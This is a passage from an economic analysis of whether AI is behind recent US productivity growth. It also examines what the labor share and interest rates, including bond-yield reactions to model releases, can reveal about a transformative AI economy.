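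Brynjolfsson interpreted this as the rising part of the J-curve, when companies profit from years of reorganizing. The article called it a "harvest phase" and mentioned a small group of companies where AI agents completed whole jobs in hours instead of weeks. It also said that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm the trend.

Official estimates of annual average productivity growth in 2025 were lower than Brynjolfsson's 2.7 percent, at 2.2 percent initially and 2.1 percent by August. Fourth-quarter growth in nonfarm business output was revised from an annual rate of 2.6 percent to 1.3 percent over the same period. Brynjolfsson's figure was a reasonable guess for productivity growth from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, since it was close to the first official estimate. A bigger problem is that the annual average had grown 3.0 percent in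 2024, so by that measure productivity growth slowed in the year when the harvest was supposed to have begun.

The calculation also cannot show what caused the growth. It subtracts growth in labor from growth in output, so the same figures would give the same result whether or not AI contributed. Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a firm that advises companies on using AI, and so has a commercial interest in the view that AI is raising productivity. This is a reason to examine the inference from faster growth to AI carefully, though anyone can check the arithmetic. Brynjolfsson also has a $400 bet with Robert Gordon about productivity growth this decade, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). The bet depends only on the growth rate, so Brynjolfsson could win it even if AI contributed nothing.

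Other economists disagreed about AI's contribution. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo found no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, saw evidence of a large contribution from AI in the fact that information and communication companies had kept cutting staff while their output boomed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reported that Goldman Sachs had found gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses of AI but no meaningful relationship across the whole economy.

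### Explanations that do not need AI

The pickup began too early for generative AI to have started it. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate the technology's spread, and that AI's effect on national productivity is still small.

A rough calculation supports them. Growth that is 0.7 points faster leaves output per hour 0.7 percent above its old trend after one year and about 3 percent above it after four. Suppose AI makes people 30 percent more productive at the work they use it for, as in Goldman's two best cases. To explain the faster growth, they would have had to use it for more than 2 percent of all work by mid-2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out, and for about a tenth of all work by late 2026. The 2026 figure is conceivable, but the 2023 figure seems much too high.

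CSIS proposes that firms have been shedding workers they had kept in reserve. Suppose a hotel needs ten workers but keeps twelve in 2021 because it expects guests to return and fears it won't be able to hire. When it lets the two extra workers go, output per worker rises 20 percent, although nobody works any differently. The growth stops once the extra workers have left.

Luck tested this across industries. Those that had kept the most surplus labor through 2021 slowed their hours growth the most afterward, a statistically significant relationship. Luck also tried six measures of how exposed each industry was to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of them predicted which industries reduced their hours growth or which had faster productivity growth. But the industry productivity data ended in 2024, so the test could not detect an effect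 that began in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures released in November 2026 would allow Luck to add 2025.

Part of the relationship with surplus labor could also come from measurement error. If statisticians overestimated an industry's hours in 2021, the industry would seem to have kept too many workers that year and shed them later, even if its workforce had never changed.

CSIS's other evidence concerns the whole economy. Compared with 2013 to 2019, growth in labor input slowed by about 1.3 points a year while output grew at much the same pace. In the boom of 1995 to 2000, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year from a norm of about 3. CSIS sees a closer match to the current pickup in the recovery after 2009, when productivity rose because firms had cut hours faster than output. The match is imperfect because hours are still rising slowly, by 0.4 percent in 2025 and 0.2 percent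 over the year to mid-2026. Output growth was also modest in early 2026, when GDP grew at annual rates of 2.5 and 2.2 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026). The bureau first put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, then raised that to 4.3 percent on November 25. The revised figure is closer to the pace of the late 1990s but covers only one quarter.

CSIS also cites a measure of total factor productivity (TFP) from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of firms working their existing staff and machines harder. It grew only 0.07 percent over the year to early 2026, while labor productivity grew about 2.5 percent. Extra equipment and a more skilled workforce, which TFP leaves out, may account for about half of that gap. They added about 1.3 points to labor productivity growth in 2025. If they added as much over this period,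 the adjustment for harder work removed roughly 1.1 of the remaining 1.2 points.

Surplus labor does not easily explain why productivity is now so high. If firms took on surplus workers during the pandemic and then shed them, productivity should have returned to its old trend. But output per hour grew 2.1 percent a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, rather than the trend rate of 1.5 percent, which left it about 4 percent above that trend. Surplus labor could explain the gap only if firms were already overstaffed in 2019 or are unusually short of staff now.

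Syverson mentions another possible explanation, that the economy became more dynamic as the pandemic eased. Americans started many new businesses and changed jobs more often around when the pickup began. Job switching can raise productivity by moving people to work that suits them better, and new firms can take business from less efficient ones. This fits the start of the pickup better than its continuation. By November 2026 few people were changing jobs, and Nicole Cervi, an economist at Wells Fargo, said in Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026) that this might be holding productivity back. New firms could still be contributing, since they often take years to grow.

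### Syverson's test across sectors

If AI is behind the pickup, productivity growth should have increased most in the sectors that use AI most. Syverson tested this by comparing two numbers for each sector. One was the share of companies using AI in a 2025 Census Bureau survey, with larger employers counting for more. The other was the change in the sector's contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25, where:

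contribution = sector's annual productivity growth × sector's share of all hours worked

For example, if productivity growth in a sector with 10 percent of all hours rises from 1 to 3 percent, the sector's contribution to overall productivity growth rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. The same acceleration in a sector with 2 percent of hours adds only 0.04 points.

Sectors that used more AI tended to have larger increases, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. With so few sectors, a correlation has to be strong to be convincing. If there were 15, for example, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1, in either direction 5 percent of the time.

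Retail productivity growth increased sharply even though few retailers used AI. Without retail, the correlation was more than twice as large and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson warns that ignoring retail is risky, because anyone who may drop an inconvenient sector after seeing the data can often find a pattern. Retail also shows that productivity in a large sector could speed up a great deal with little AI, so at least some of the national pickup probably has another cause.

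Another limitation is that the period starts in 2019, so it includes the pandemic and about three years before ChatGPT's release, while the survey measures AI use at the end of the period. A sector could therefore have become more productive in 2021 but not adopted AI until 2025.

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) used a simpler comparison, sorting industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services. But the differences between the groups had been fairly stable over time, which is weaker evidence of an AI effect than a widening gap would be.

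### The information sector

The clearest acceleration is in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the sector rose 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. Since 2010, growth has averaged 7.7 percent a year in the sector and 1.2 percent in the whole economy. Because the sector usually grows faster, the relevant comparison is with its own average, which it exceeded by 6 percentage points.

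That increase adds more to national productivity growth than the information sector's 1.8 percent share of employment suggests. Weighted by employment, the sector's extra growth would be worth about 0.1 points nationally. But its workers produce much more than average, and it accounts for roughly 5 or 6 percent of GDP. Weighted by output, the extra growth is worth about 0.3 points, around a third of the amount by which growth in national output per worker exceeded its average that year. Syverson's test weights sectors by hours, so it gives little weight to the sector where an AI effect is easiest to see.

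It is less clear what the effect consists of. Data centers produce a lot with few employees, and companies that develop AI models sell software. The sector's output per worker could rise sharply because customers were buying AI, even if its own programmers had become no more productive. The St. Louis Fed figures also measure output per worker instead of per hour, and one strong year could partly be noise.

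### Building data centers and using AI

AI can raise measured productivity while companies are still building data centers. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a commentary for investors, attributes much of recent GDP growth to AI investment, which it describes as needing little labor. If so, output would grow faster than hours worked, which would raise measured productivity even if AI didn't help anyone work better.

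How well this explanation works depends on where the equipment comes from, because GDP includes investment but subtracts imports. The table starts with an imaginary economy that produces $80,000 in 1,000 hours of work, and each other row changes one thing about it.

| | GDP | Hours | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $80,000 | 1,000 | $80.00 |
| Building a $10,000 data center with $7,000 of imported servers | $83,000 | 1,040 | $79.81 |
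| Building the same data center with servers made at home | $90,000 | 1,060 | $84.91 |
| Running a finished data center and selling $4,000 of computing abroad | $84,000 | 1,010 | $83.17 |
| Using AI to produce 2 percent more in the same hours | $81,600 | 1,000 | $81.60 |

If the servers are imported, the project raises GDP but slightly lowers output per hour, because construction produces less per hour than the rest of this economy. GSFM's argument works well only if the country makes the expensive equipment itself. The United States imports much of it, so the investment boom has probably raised measured productivity less than one would expect from the amount spent.

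Soto and colleagues estimated the boom's contribution to American GDP growth by adding up software, data center buildings, power facilities and computers, then adjusting for trade in computers and parts. The contribution was substantial from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026 and came mostly from software and computers. It varied widely from quarter to quarter because imports sometimes offset much of the investment. The estimate also includes software and office computers unrelated to AI, and it measures growth in output, which the table shows can rise without a gain in output per hour.

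*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) likewise separates investment in AI from production of AI services. A finished data center needs few workers, so running it can raise labor productivity for years, though TFP would rise much less. Construction adds to output only while companies keep building. A government that mistook a construction boom for productive use of AI would expect growth to continue after the building stopped.

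### What would settle the cause

The timing makes it unlikely that AI started the pickup, but AI could be contributing now. For example, if job switching added 0.7 points to growth in 2023 and nothing in 2026, while AI added nothing in 2023 and 0.7 points in 2026, the national growth rate would be the same in both years. Syverson thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts. This is a good argument against temporary explanations such as surplus labor, which has to run out, but a weaker one against lasting changes such as better matches between people and jobs.

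A comparison of sectors has a different weakness, which a simple equation shows:

increase in a sector's productivity growth = *a* + *b* × AI use + other causes

Here *a* is the increase that all sectors share. If AI helped every sector equally, its whole effect would be in *a*, and *b* would be zero. If well-run companies adopted AI early and were also improving for other reasons, *b* would be positive even if AI had no effect. The result can also depend on when AI is assumed to have spread, as it did in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*.

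Better evidence comes from cases where similar people or firms get AI at different times. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. In the simplest version of this method:

effect of AI = change among those who have it − change among those still waiting

The assistant raised the number of problems that agents solved per hour by about 15 percent on average. Anything that affects all the agents, such as a recovery in demand, cancels out when those with the assistant are compared with those without it. This comparison is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation across sectors, but it concerns one kind of job.

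Applying the method to whole firms would come closer to answering the national question. Soto and colleagues point out that a gain on one task can disappear inside a firm if another step holds up production. Executives' opinions are a poor substitute for measurement. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American companies, found that measured gains lagged behind the improvements executives perceived.

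The survey also found that the gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. This complicates comparisons between firms because higher demand for one firm may come at the expense of another. Suppose two firms each sell $100 of goods. One adopts AI and its sales rise to $105, while the other's fall to $95. Comparing them would suggest that AI produced a gain of about 10 percent, even though their combined sales did not change. Economists would have to measure competitors' losses and subtract them.

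If they could do that, the national figure would be easy to calculate. Suppose firms using AI produce 30 percent of national output, and AI has raised their productivity by 3 percent over three years, after subtracting competitors' losses. AI would then have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to national productivity growth, nearly half of the pickup Syverson measured.

The main information missing from the data is when each firm started using AI and how heavily it has used it since. AI companies have this information about their customers, and a statistical agency could match it with firms' output and hours to compare firms that use AI with firms that don't. The comparison will get harder if the agency waits, because fewer firms will be left that have not adopted AI.

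## What the labor share can reveal

Productivity figures measure how much an economy produces per hour of work, but not how the resulting income is divided. If AI takes over tasks from people, more of that income may go to whoever owns the machines. In the extreme case that Trammell and Korinek describe, labor's share of income falls toward zero. Before that point, automation can raise or lower it.

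### How automation moves the share

Economists usually start with a production function in which the elasticity of substitution is constant:

output = (*a* × capital^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *a*) × labor^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

This is Jones and Tonetti's formula with capital and labor in place of tasks. Here *a* is the importance of capital, and σ is the elasticity between capital and labor. If competition pays each input what one more unit of it would add to output, then:

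capital's income ÷ labor's income = (*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)) × (capital ÷ labor)^((σ−1)/σ)

More capital per worker raises capital's share of income when σ is above 1 and lowers it when σ is below 1, as with computing in Nordhaus's model. The table shows labor's share if it starts at 60 percent and the number of workers stays the same.

| Capital | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
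| Doubles | 75% | 60% | 57% | 51% |
| Grows tenfold | 94% | 60% | 49% | 32% |
| Grows a hundredfold | 99% | 60% | 37% | 13% |

Workers' pay can rise even when labor's share of income falls. If σ is 2 and capital grows tenfold, labor's share falls to 32 percent, but output more than triples and each worker earns about 86 percent more. Tabarrok (2026, *The Labor Share Fell. So What?*) also questions whether a falling share means income has moved from workers to owners.

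Most studies put σ below 1, so according to the table, a large increase in AI servers would raise labor's share if machines kept doing the same tasks, as the formula assumes. But AI is important mainly because it can do new tasks.

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 150 machines, and each machine can do as much of a task in a day as a worker can. Machines do a fraction β of all tasks and people do the rest. If σ now measures how easily one task makes up for another:

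capital's income ÷ labor's income = (β ÷ (1 − β))^(1/σ) × (machines ÷ workers)^((σ−1)/σ)

With σ at 0.5, the results are:

| Tasks that machines do | Machines | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 60% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 94% |
| 60% | 150 | 40% |
| 60% | 1,500 | 87% |
| 80% | 1,500 | 48% |
| 90% | 1,500 | 16% |

Adding machines to tasks that are already automated raises labor's share of income, because the tasks that still need people become the bottleneck. Automating more tasks lowers labor's share, even though the elasticity of substitution, σ, is well below 1.

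The two effects can also cancel. If the number of machines grows tenfold while the share of work they do rises from 50 to 76 percent, labor's share of income stays at 60 percent, and output and pay both more than quadruple. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used a model of this kind to explain how economies could automate for so long without much change in labor's share of income.

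### Why official figures disagree about the level

In the third quarter of 2026, American employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything that people and companies earn from production, and in principle it equals GDP. 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which employees receive less than half of it.

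In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, employees' annual share starts at 49.5 percent in 1929, peaks at 58.4 percent in 1970, and falls to 56.6 percent in 2000 and 50.9 percent in 2025. Comparing 2025 with 1929 is a little misleading because the series counts only employees, and far more Americans worked for themselves back then, many of them on farms. Labor as a whole probably received a much larger share in 1929 than it does now.

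The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labor share at 53.0 percent in the same quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947. It covers only nonfarm business, and it adds an estimate of what the self-employed earn for their work. An imaginary economy with roughly American proportions shows how the two agencies can reach different levels from the same facts:

| | Output | Employees' pay | Estimated pay of the self-employed |
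|---|---|---|---|
| Business | $76 | $36 | $4 |
| Government and nonprofits | $16 | $13 | $0 |
| Homes that people own and live in | $8 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $100 | $49 | $4 |

Employees receive $49 of the $100, or 49 percent. By the other method, labor receives $40 of the $76 that business produces, or 53 percent.

Other definitions give much higher figures. The Economic Policy Institute's *Workers' share of corporate income hasn't recovered* counts only income in the corporate sector, and workers received about 80 percent of it around 1980. Comparing that figure with the 49.6 percent for 2026 would wrongly suggest that the labor share had collapsed.

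### Changes in the share that have nothing to do with automation

To estimate the pay of the self-employed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees in their sector. If those employees earn $45 an hour, a consultant who works 2,000 hours and makes $150,000 is counted as having $90,000 of labor income and $60,000 of capital income, even if the business owns nothing but a laptop. A shopkeeper in the same sector who works the same hours and makes $40,000 is also counted as having $90,000 of labor income, along with a capital loss of $50,000.

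Taxes make this problem worse. A dentist who owns a practice can often pay less tax by taking a smaller salary and more profit. The labor share then falls even though the work is the same. Economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share since 2000 to changes like this, according to *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*. Most of the missing labor income is in professional services, finance and health care, where owners and workers are often the same people.

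Pay in company stock can push the measured labor share the other way. American statisticians generally count stock as pay when employees take full ownership of it, at that day's price. If an engineer was promised $100,000 of stock in 2023 and received it in 2026, when it was worth $400,000, the whole $400,000 would count as labor income in 2026. A boom in AI companies' stock prices can therefore raise the labor share, and a crash can lower it. If the engineer keeps the stock, any further rise in its price is not counted in national income.

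Depreciation matters because part of a company's income only replaces equipment that has worn out. Suppose output is $100, pay is $55 and depreciation is $15. Labor receives 55 percent of gross output but about 65 percent of what remains after depreciation. If pay falls to $52 and depreciation rises to $20, the gross share falls 3 points while the net share stays at about 65 percent. AI chips become outdated quickly, so buying more of them could have this effect. The Heritage Foundation's *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948* reports that labor's share of net nonfarm business income was 68.5 percent in 1948 and 68.8 percent in 2014. By this measure, the long decline looks much less dramatic, although the data stop before the latest fall.

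Housing affects only the broader series, which includes the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. In the imaginary economy above, a rise in that rent from $8 to $10 would lower employees' share from 49 to 48 percent without changing anyone's pay.

Accounting rules can lower the labor share just as easily. Suppose a company sells $100 of goods and pays $60 in wages, including $10 to programmers who write software for its own use.

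| | Software as a running cost | Software as investment |
|---|---|---|
| Goods sold | $100 | $100 |
| Software the company makes for itself | Not counted | $10 |
| Output | $100 | $110 |
| Wages | $60 | $60 |
| Capital income | $40 | $50 |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 54.5% |

The BEA made this change for software in 1999 and for research in 2013. Because it also recalculated earlier years, the change alone did not create a sudden drop. But companies now spend far more on software and research, so the gap between the two methods has grown. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in 2020 that this explains the entire decline in the American labor share. Critics reply that the investment is real and that somebody owns the income from it. When the United States starts counting data as an asset, as the 2025 international standard requires, the measured share will probably fall again.

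Revisions can be as large as several years of the long-run decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported a labor share of 53.8 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025, then a record low. By May 2026 it had revised that to 54.4 percent, according to the newsletter post *Productivity*, which gave the first estimate for the first quarter of 2026 as 54.1 percent. A month later the bureau cut the first-quarter estimate to 53.7 percent. In September its estimate for the second quarter was 52.8 percent. In November the bureau called 53.0 percent the lowest on record, so it must have revised the 52.8 percent figure upward. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr still cited 52.8 percent in a speech published a week later, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

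### Rival explanations for the decline

About 70 percent of the fall in employees' share since 2000 had happened by 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Generative AI cannot explain that part, though older kinds of automation might. Fortune (2026) quotes one observer who blames automation for displacing workers and concentrating income among the owners of capital, and cites the strong productivity growth of late 2025. That growth is consistent with this explanation and with several others.

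One of those is market power. If a company spends $60 on labor and $40 on equipment and sells its output for $100, labor's share is 60 percent. If its competitors disappear and it raises the price to $120 while using the same workers and machines, the share falls to 50 percent. An industry's labor share can also fall without any company changing its prices. Suppose one company pays 70 percent of its output in wages and its rival pays 40 percent. If they are the same size, the industry's labor share is 55 percent. If the rival grows to two-thirds of the industry's output, the share falls to 50 percent.

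Trade lowers the labor share when companies move their most labor-intensive work abroad and keep design and management at home. Weaker unions lower it because workers have less power to bargain over profits. GDN Online lists both among the causes of the American decline. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis has found declines in other countries too, according to an abstract quoted in *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026). Those declines count against explanations that rely only on American tax or labor law, but much less against technology or trade, which affect many countries at once.

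Interest rates may also be connected to the labor share. *The R*–Labor Share Nexus* (Cho and Williams, 2026) uses a simple model in which structural changes that move the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy, also move the labor share. If the model is right, interest rates and capital's share are not independent evidence of transformation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, however, counts them as separate indicators and rates capital's share as strong evidence.

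### Whether the latest fall is different

In *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026) compared the fall since the pandemic with earlier ones. They found that the share had moved with the business cycle much as before, and that shifts of activity within the economy had played a similar part. Audoly told S&P Global (2026) that the share seemed to be falling in all industries. Because AI use differs greatly between industries, this suggests a common cause, such as prices rising faster than wages.

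Their study appeared in June, before the low figures for the middle of 2026. A straight line fitted to the BEA's annual figures for 2000 to 2019 falls by about 0.19 percentage points a year. Extended to 2025, the line gives 51.1 percent, and the actual figure was 50.9. For the third quarter of 2026 it gives 50.8 percent, 1.2 points above the actual figure. The share was just as far below the line in 2006 and 2012, and it later recovered both times. The latest reading is therefore at the edge of the share's usual range, and a single quarter is noisier than a full year.

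Rising prices explain much of the drop in employees' share in the second quarter of 2026, and profits rose with them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated in September that nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output had risen at an annual rate of 43 percent. Consumer prices rose at a 5.3 percent rate, or 3.6 percent without food and energy, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, so food and energy were a large part of the surge. Wages usually take time to catch up after such a surge. The case for a new trend will be much stronger if employees' share is still below 50 percent once wages have had that time.

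Even the part of the fall in the labor share that comes from productivity may have little to do with AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

### Engels' pause

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the best-known case of wages falling behind output during a transformation. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12 percent. Allen called this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English working class appeared in 1845, as the pause was ending. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent.

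Allen's explanation resembles the task model above. New machines and factories made capital more valuable, but Britain had too little of it, so profits rose. Owners reinvested those profits, capital became more plentiful, and wages eventually caught up. Historians still disagree about how badly workers did. Gregory Clark's wage estimates, for example, show larger gains in the early nineteenth century than the series Allen used.

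If the prices of what workers bought and what they made had risen equally, wage and output growth at Allen's rates would have lowered a labor share of 60 percent to about 46 percent. A statistical office with perfect data could have seen the fall decades before growth peaked. But 14 points in 60 years is only 0.23 points a year, barely faster than the American trend from 2000 to 2019. From the labor share alone, it would have been hard to distinguish the effects of the Industrial Revolution from those of a change in tax avoidance.

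### The labor share as a warning

The labor share is most useful as a warning of lost wages, since it falls whenever pay grows more slowly than the value of output. It offers less warning of faster growth. In Trammell and Korinek's model of an economy with expensive robots, the share starts to fall only when growth starts to rise. The labor share would also give no sign of a dangerous system inside a laboratory.

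A small change in the labor share can take years to recognize. Between 2000 and 2019, employees' share strayed as much as 1.2 percentage points from its trend. If AI lowered the share by an extra half point a year, the effect would take about two and a half years to exceed that range, or longer if other causes were raising the share. If AI lowered it by an extra 5 points a year, the effect would exceed the range in about three months.

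The labor share could even rise at first if AI caused sudden layoffs and a recession, because profits might fall faster than pay. The share rose from 53.3 percent in 2019 to 54.6 percent in 2020, when the economy shut down and other incomes fell more than pay.

Attributing a fall in the labor share to AI would require more detailed data than the national figure. Comparing early and late adopters of AI would work here too, using companies' labor shares instead of their productivity. A government would also have to rule out price increases, changes in how owners take their income, and higher spending on software as causes. In July, Barr described displacing workers as one way AI could widen inequality (Federal Reserve, 2026), but inequality between workers can grow without any change in labor's total share.

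Suppose 100 people each earn $600 in an economy that produces $100,000. AI replaces 20 of them, who together earned $12,000. The five people who know how to run the AI each get a raise of $2,400, for a total of $12,000. If output is unchanged, the labor share stays at 60 percent, although a fifth of the workforce has lost its income. Output per hour rises 25 percent if the others work the same hours, so the change would appear in the productivity figures but not in the labor share. Neither figure would show whether the people who lost their work were mainly young people just starting out.

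## Interest rates, payroll records and AI use as earlier signals

National income figures can miss job losses among young people, but payroll records can show them within weeks. Bond prices might give even earlier notice, because they depend on what investors expect over the coming decades. AI companies also know how their customers use AI every day, long before that use affects GDP. The four tests of a warning apply here too: an indicator has to move early, rarely raise false alarms, let people trace the movement to AI, and leave time to act.

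### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a forum post that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates would already be high. The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so rates rise until enough people are willing to lend. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either belief should raise rates before growth changes.

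Their paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), starts from a standard equation:

*r* = *ρ* + *g* ÷ *σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *ρ* is how much people prefer having something now to having it later, including the risk of not being alive later. The elasticity *σ*, which is different from those in the production functions, measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. If *σ* is 1 and *ρ* is 1 percent, then 1 percent growth gives a real rate of 2 percent, and 30 percent growth gives 31 percent.

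Investors are never certain, so an early warning would depend on how rates respond to a small chance of a transformation. Suppose they think that in five years growth might jump from 1 to 30 percent and stay there. A ten-year bond's price is an average over the two possible futures, which gives these yields:

| Chance of a transformation in five years | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
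| 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 6.8% |
| 100% | 16.5% |

A 10 percent chance of the largest economic change in history would raise the ten-year interest rate by only 0.8 percentage points. The effect is small because money is worth most to people in the future where they stay poor, so that future has the most weight in bond prices. A 10 percent chance of human extinction within ten years would add about 1 percentage point.

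The extra interest would come entirely from the later years. With a 10 percent chance of a transformation, the five-year rate would stay at 2 percent, while the rate for the following five years would rise to about 3.6 percent. Investors can calculate forward rates like the second one by comparing bonds of different maturities, and these would give a rough idea of when the market expected the change.

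Uncertainty works in the opposite direction. If people don't know how fast consumption will grow, they save more in case things go badly, and the equation becomes:

*r* = *ρ* + *g* ÷ *σ* − variance of growth ÷ (2*σ*²)

Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and AI raises expected growth by 1 percentage point, which adds 2 points to the interest rate. If AI also raises the standard deviation of annual growth from 2 to 12 points, the extra uncertainty subtracts 2.8 points, so the rate falls by 0.8 points.

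Chow and colleagues discuss two other ways that faster growth could leave rates unchanged. People may care mostly about being richer than their neighbors, so growth that enriches everyone equally would give nobody a reason to save less. Or new goods may keep extra money valuable however rich people become, as in Trammell's argument about GDP. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) likewise objects that economic growth is not a single thing. In both of the cases Chow and colleagues discuss, expecting extinction would still raise rates.

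### How well rates have followed growth

Most researchers who study interest rates and growth have to estimate what inflation people expected. Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which show the real rate directly. They compared these rates with professional forecasts of growth and inflation covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their expectations of ten-year growth by 1 percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. If the true effect is half a point, then even if people were certain that AI would transform the economy in five years, the ten-year rate would rise only to about 9 percent instead of 16.5 percent.

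Changes in expected growth are only loosely related to changes in real interest rates, and explained no more than a tenth of them in any of the regressions. To avoid outliers, the regressions also excluded surveys in which expected GDP growth had moved more than half a percentage point since the previous survey. Including those surveys did not change the direction of the results, but a jump to 30 percent growth is so far outside the data that the estimates are a poor guide to how much real rates would move.

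Studies of individuals support the part of the argument about death. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

In 2023 real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. Anyone who uses rates as a warning has to assume that investors are not making this mistake, which cannot be confirmed from the rates alone. In a podcast recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on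 Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

### Bond yields around the release of new models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds fell around these dates by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If news of faster AI progress made investors expect more growth, impressive releases should have raised interest rates.

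Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to separate good news from disappointments. They checked whether the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around each release. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13, and yields fell clearly only around the 17.

Many other things move bond markets, so they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, random dates produced a result as extreme as that for the 17 releases less than 1 percent of the time, after a correction for testing many kinds of bond. With 30 days on either side, they did so 4 percent of the time. A different test, which keeps the release dates and shifts the bond data in time, gave 3 percent for the shorter window and 12 percent for the longer one. The result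 also held when they dropped any single date, including March 14, 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

The finding is hard to fit into the simple theory. Taken literally, it would mean that each release lowered investors' expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, it would mean that each release lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these changes seem surprisingly large and describe several other explanations.

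One explanation is that AI makes shareholders richer while people who buy safe bonds expect to earn less, so the bond buyers save more even though the economy grows faster. Another is that most of the gains go to rich households, which save a large part of any extra income. A third is that AI might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, but the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

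These results cast doubt on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's decision to count a high real rate as evidence of transformation. So does Nordhaus's draft, in which rates fall as capital becomes abundant. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, also finds no consistent evidence that rates have risen in response to AI developments. A government that watched only for rising rates could have misread investors' reaction to faster AI progress as a sign that transformation was not coming.

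### What raised long-term rates in 2026

The ten-year American real rate nevertheless rose from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 2.91 percent on December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). If expected growth explained the whole rise, the calculation behind the table above would put the chance of a transformation in five years at about 16 percent. But investors had several other reasons to demand higher rates.

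Inflation does not seem to be the main reason yields rose. In July the ten-year yield was about 4.7 percent, and bond prices implied expected inflation of 2.28 percent (Axios, *The great rate reset*, 2026). By December the yield had risen to 5.07 percent, while implied inflation had slipped to about 2.2 percent. The increase extended beyond the United States. In August, Robertson reported that real borrowing costs across major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade (*AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026).

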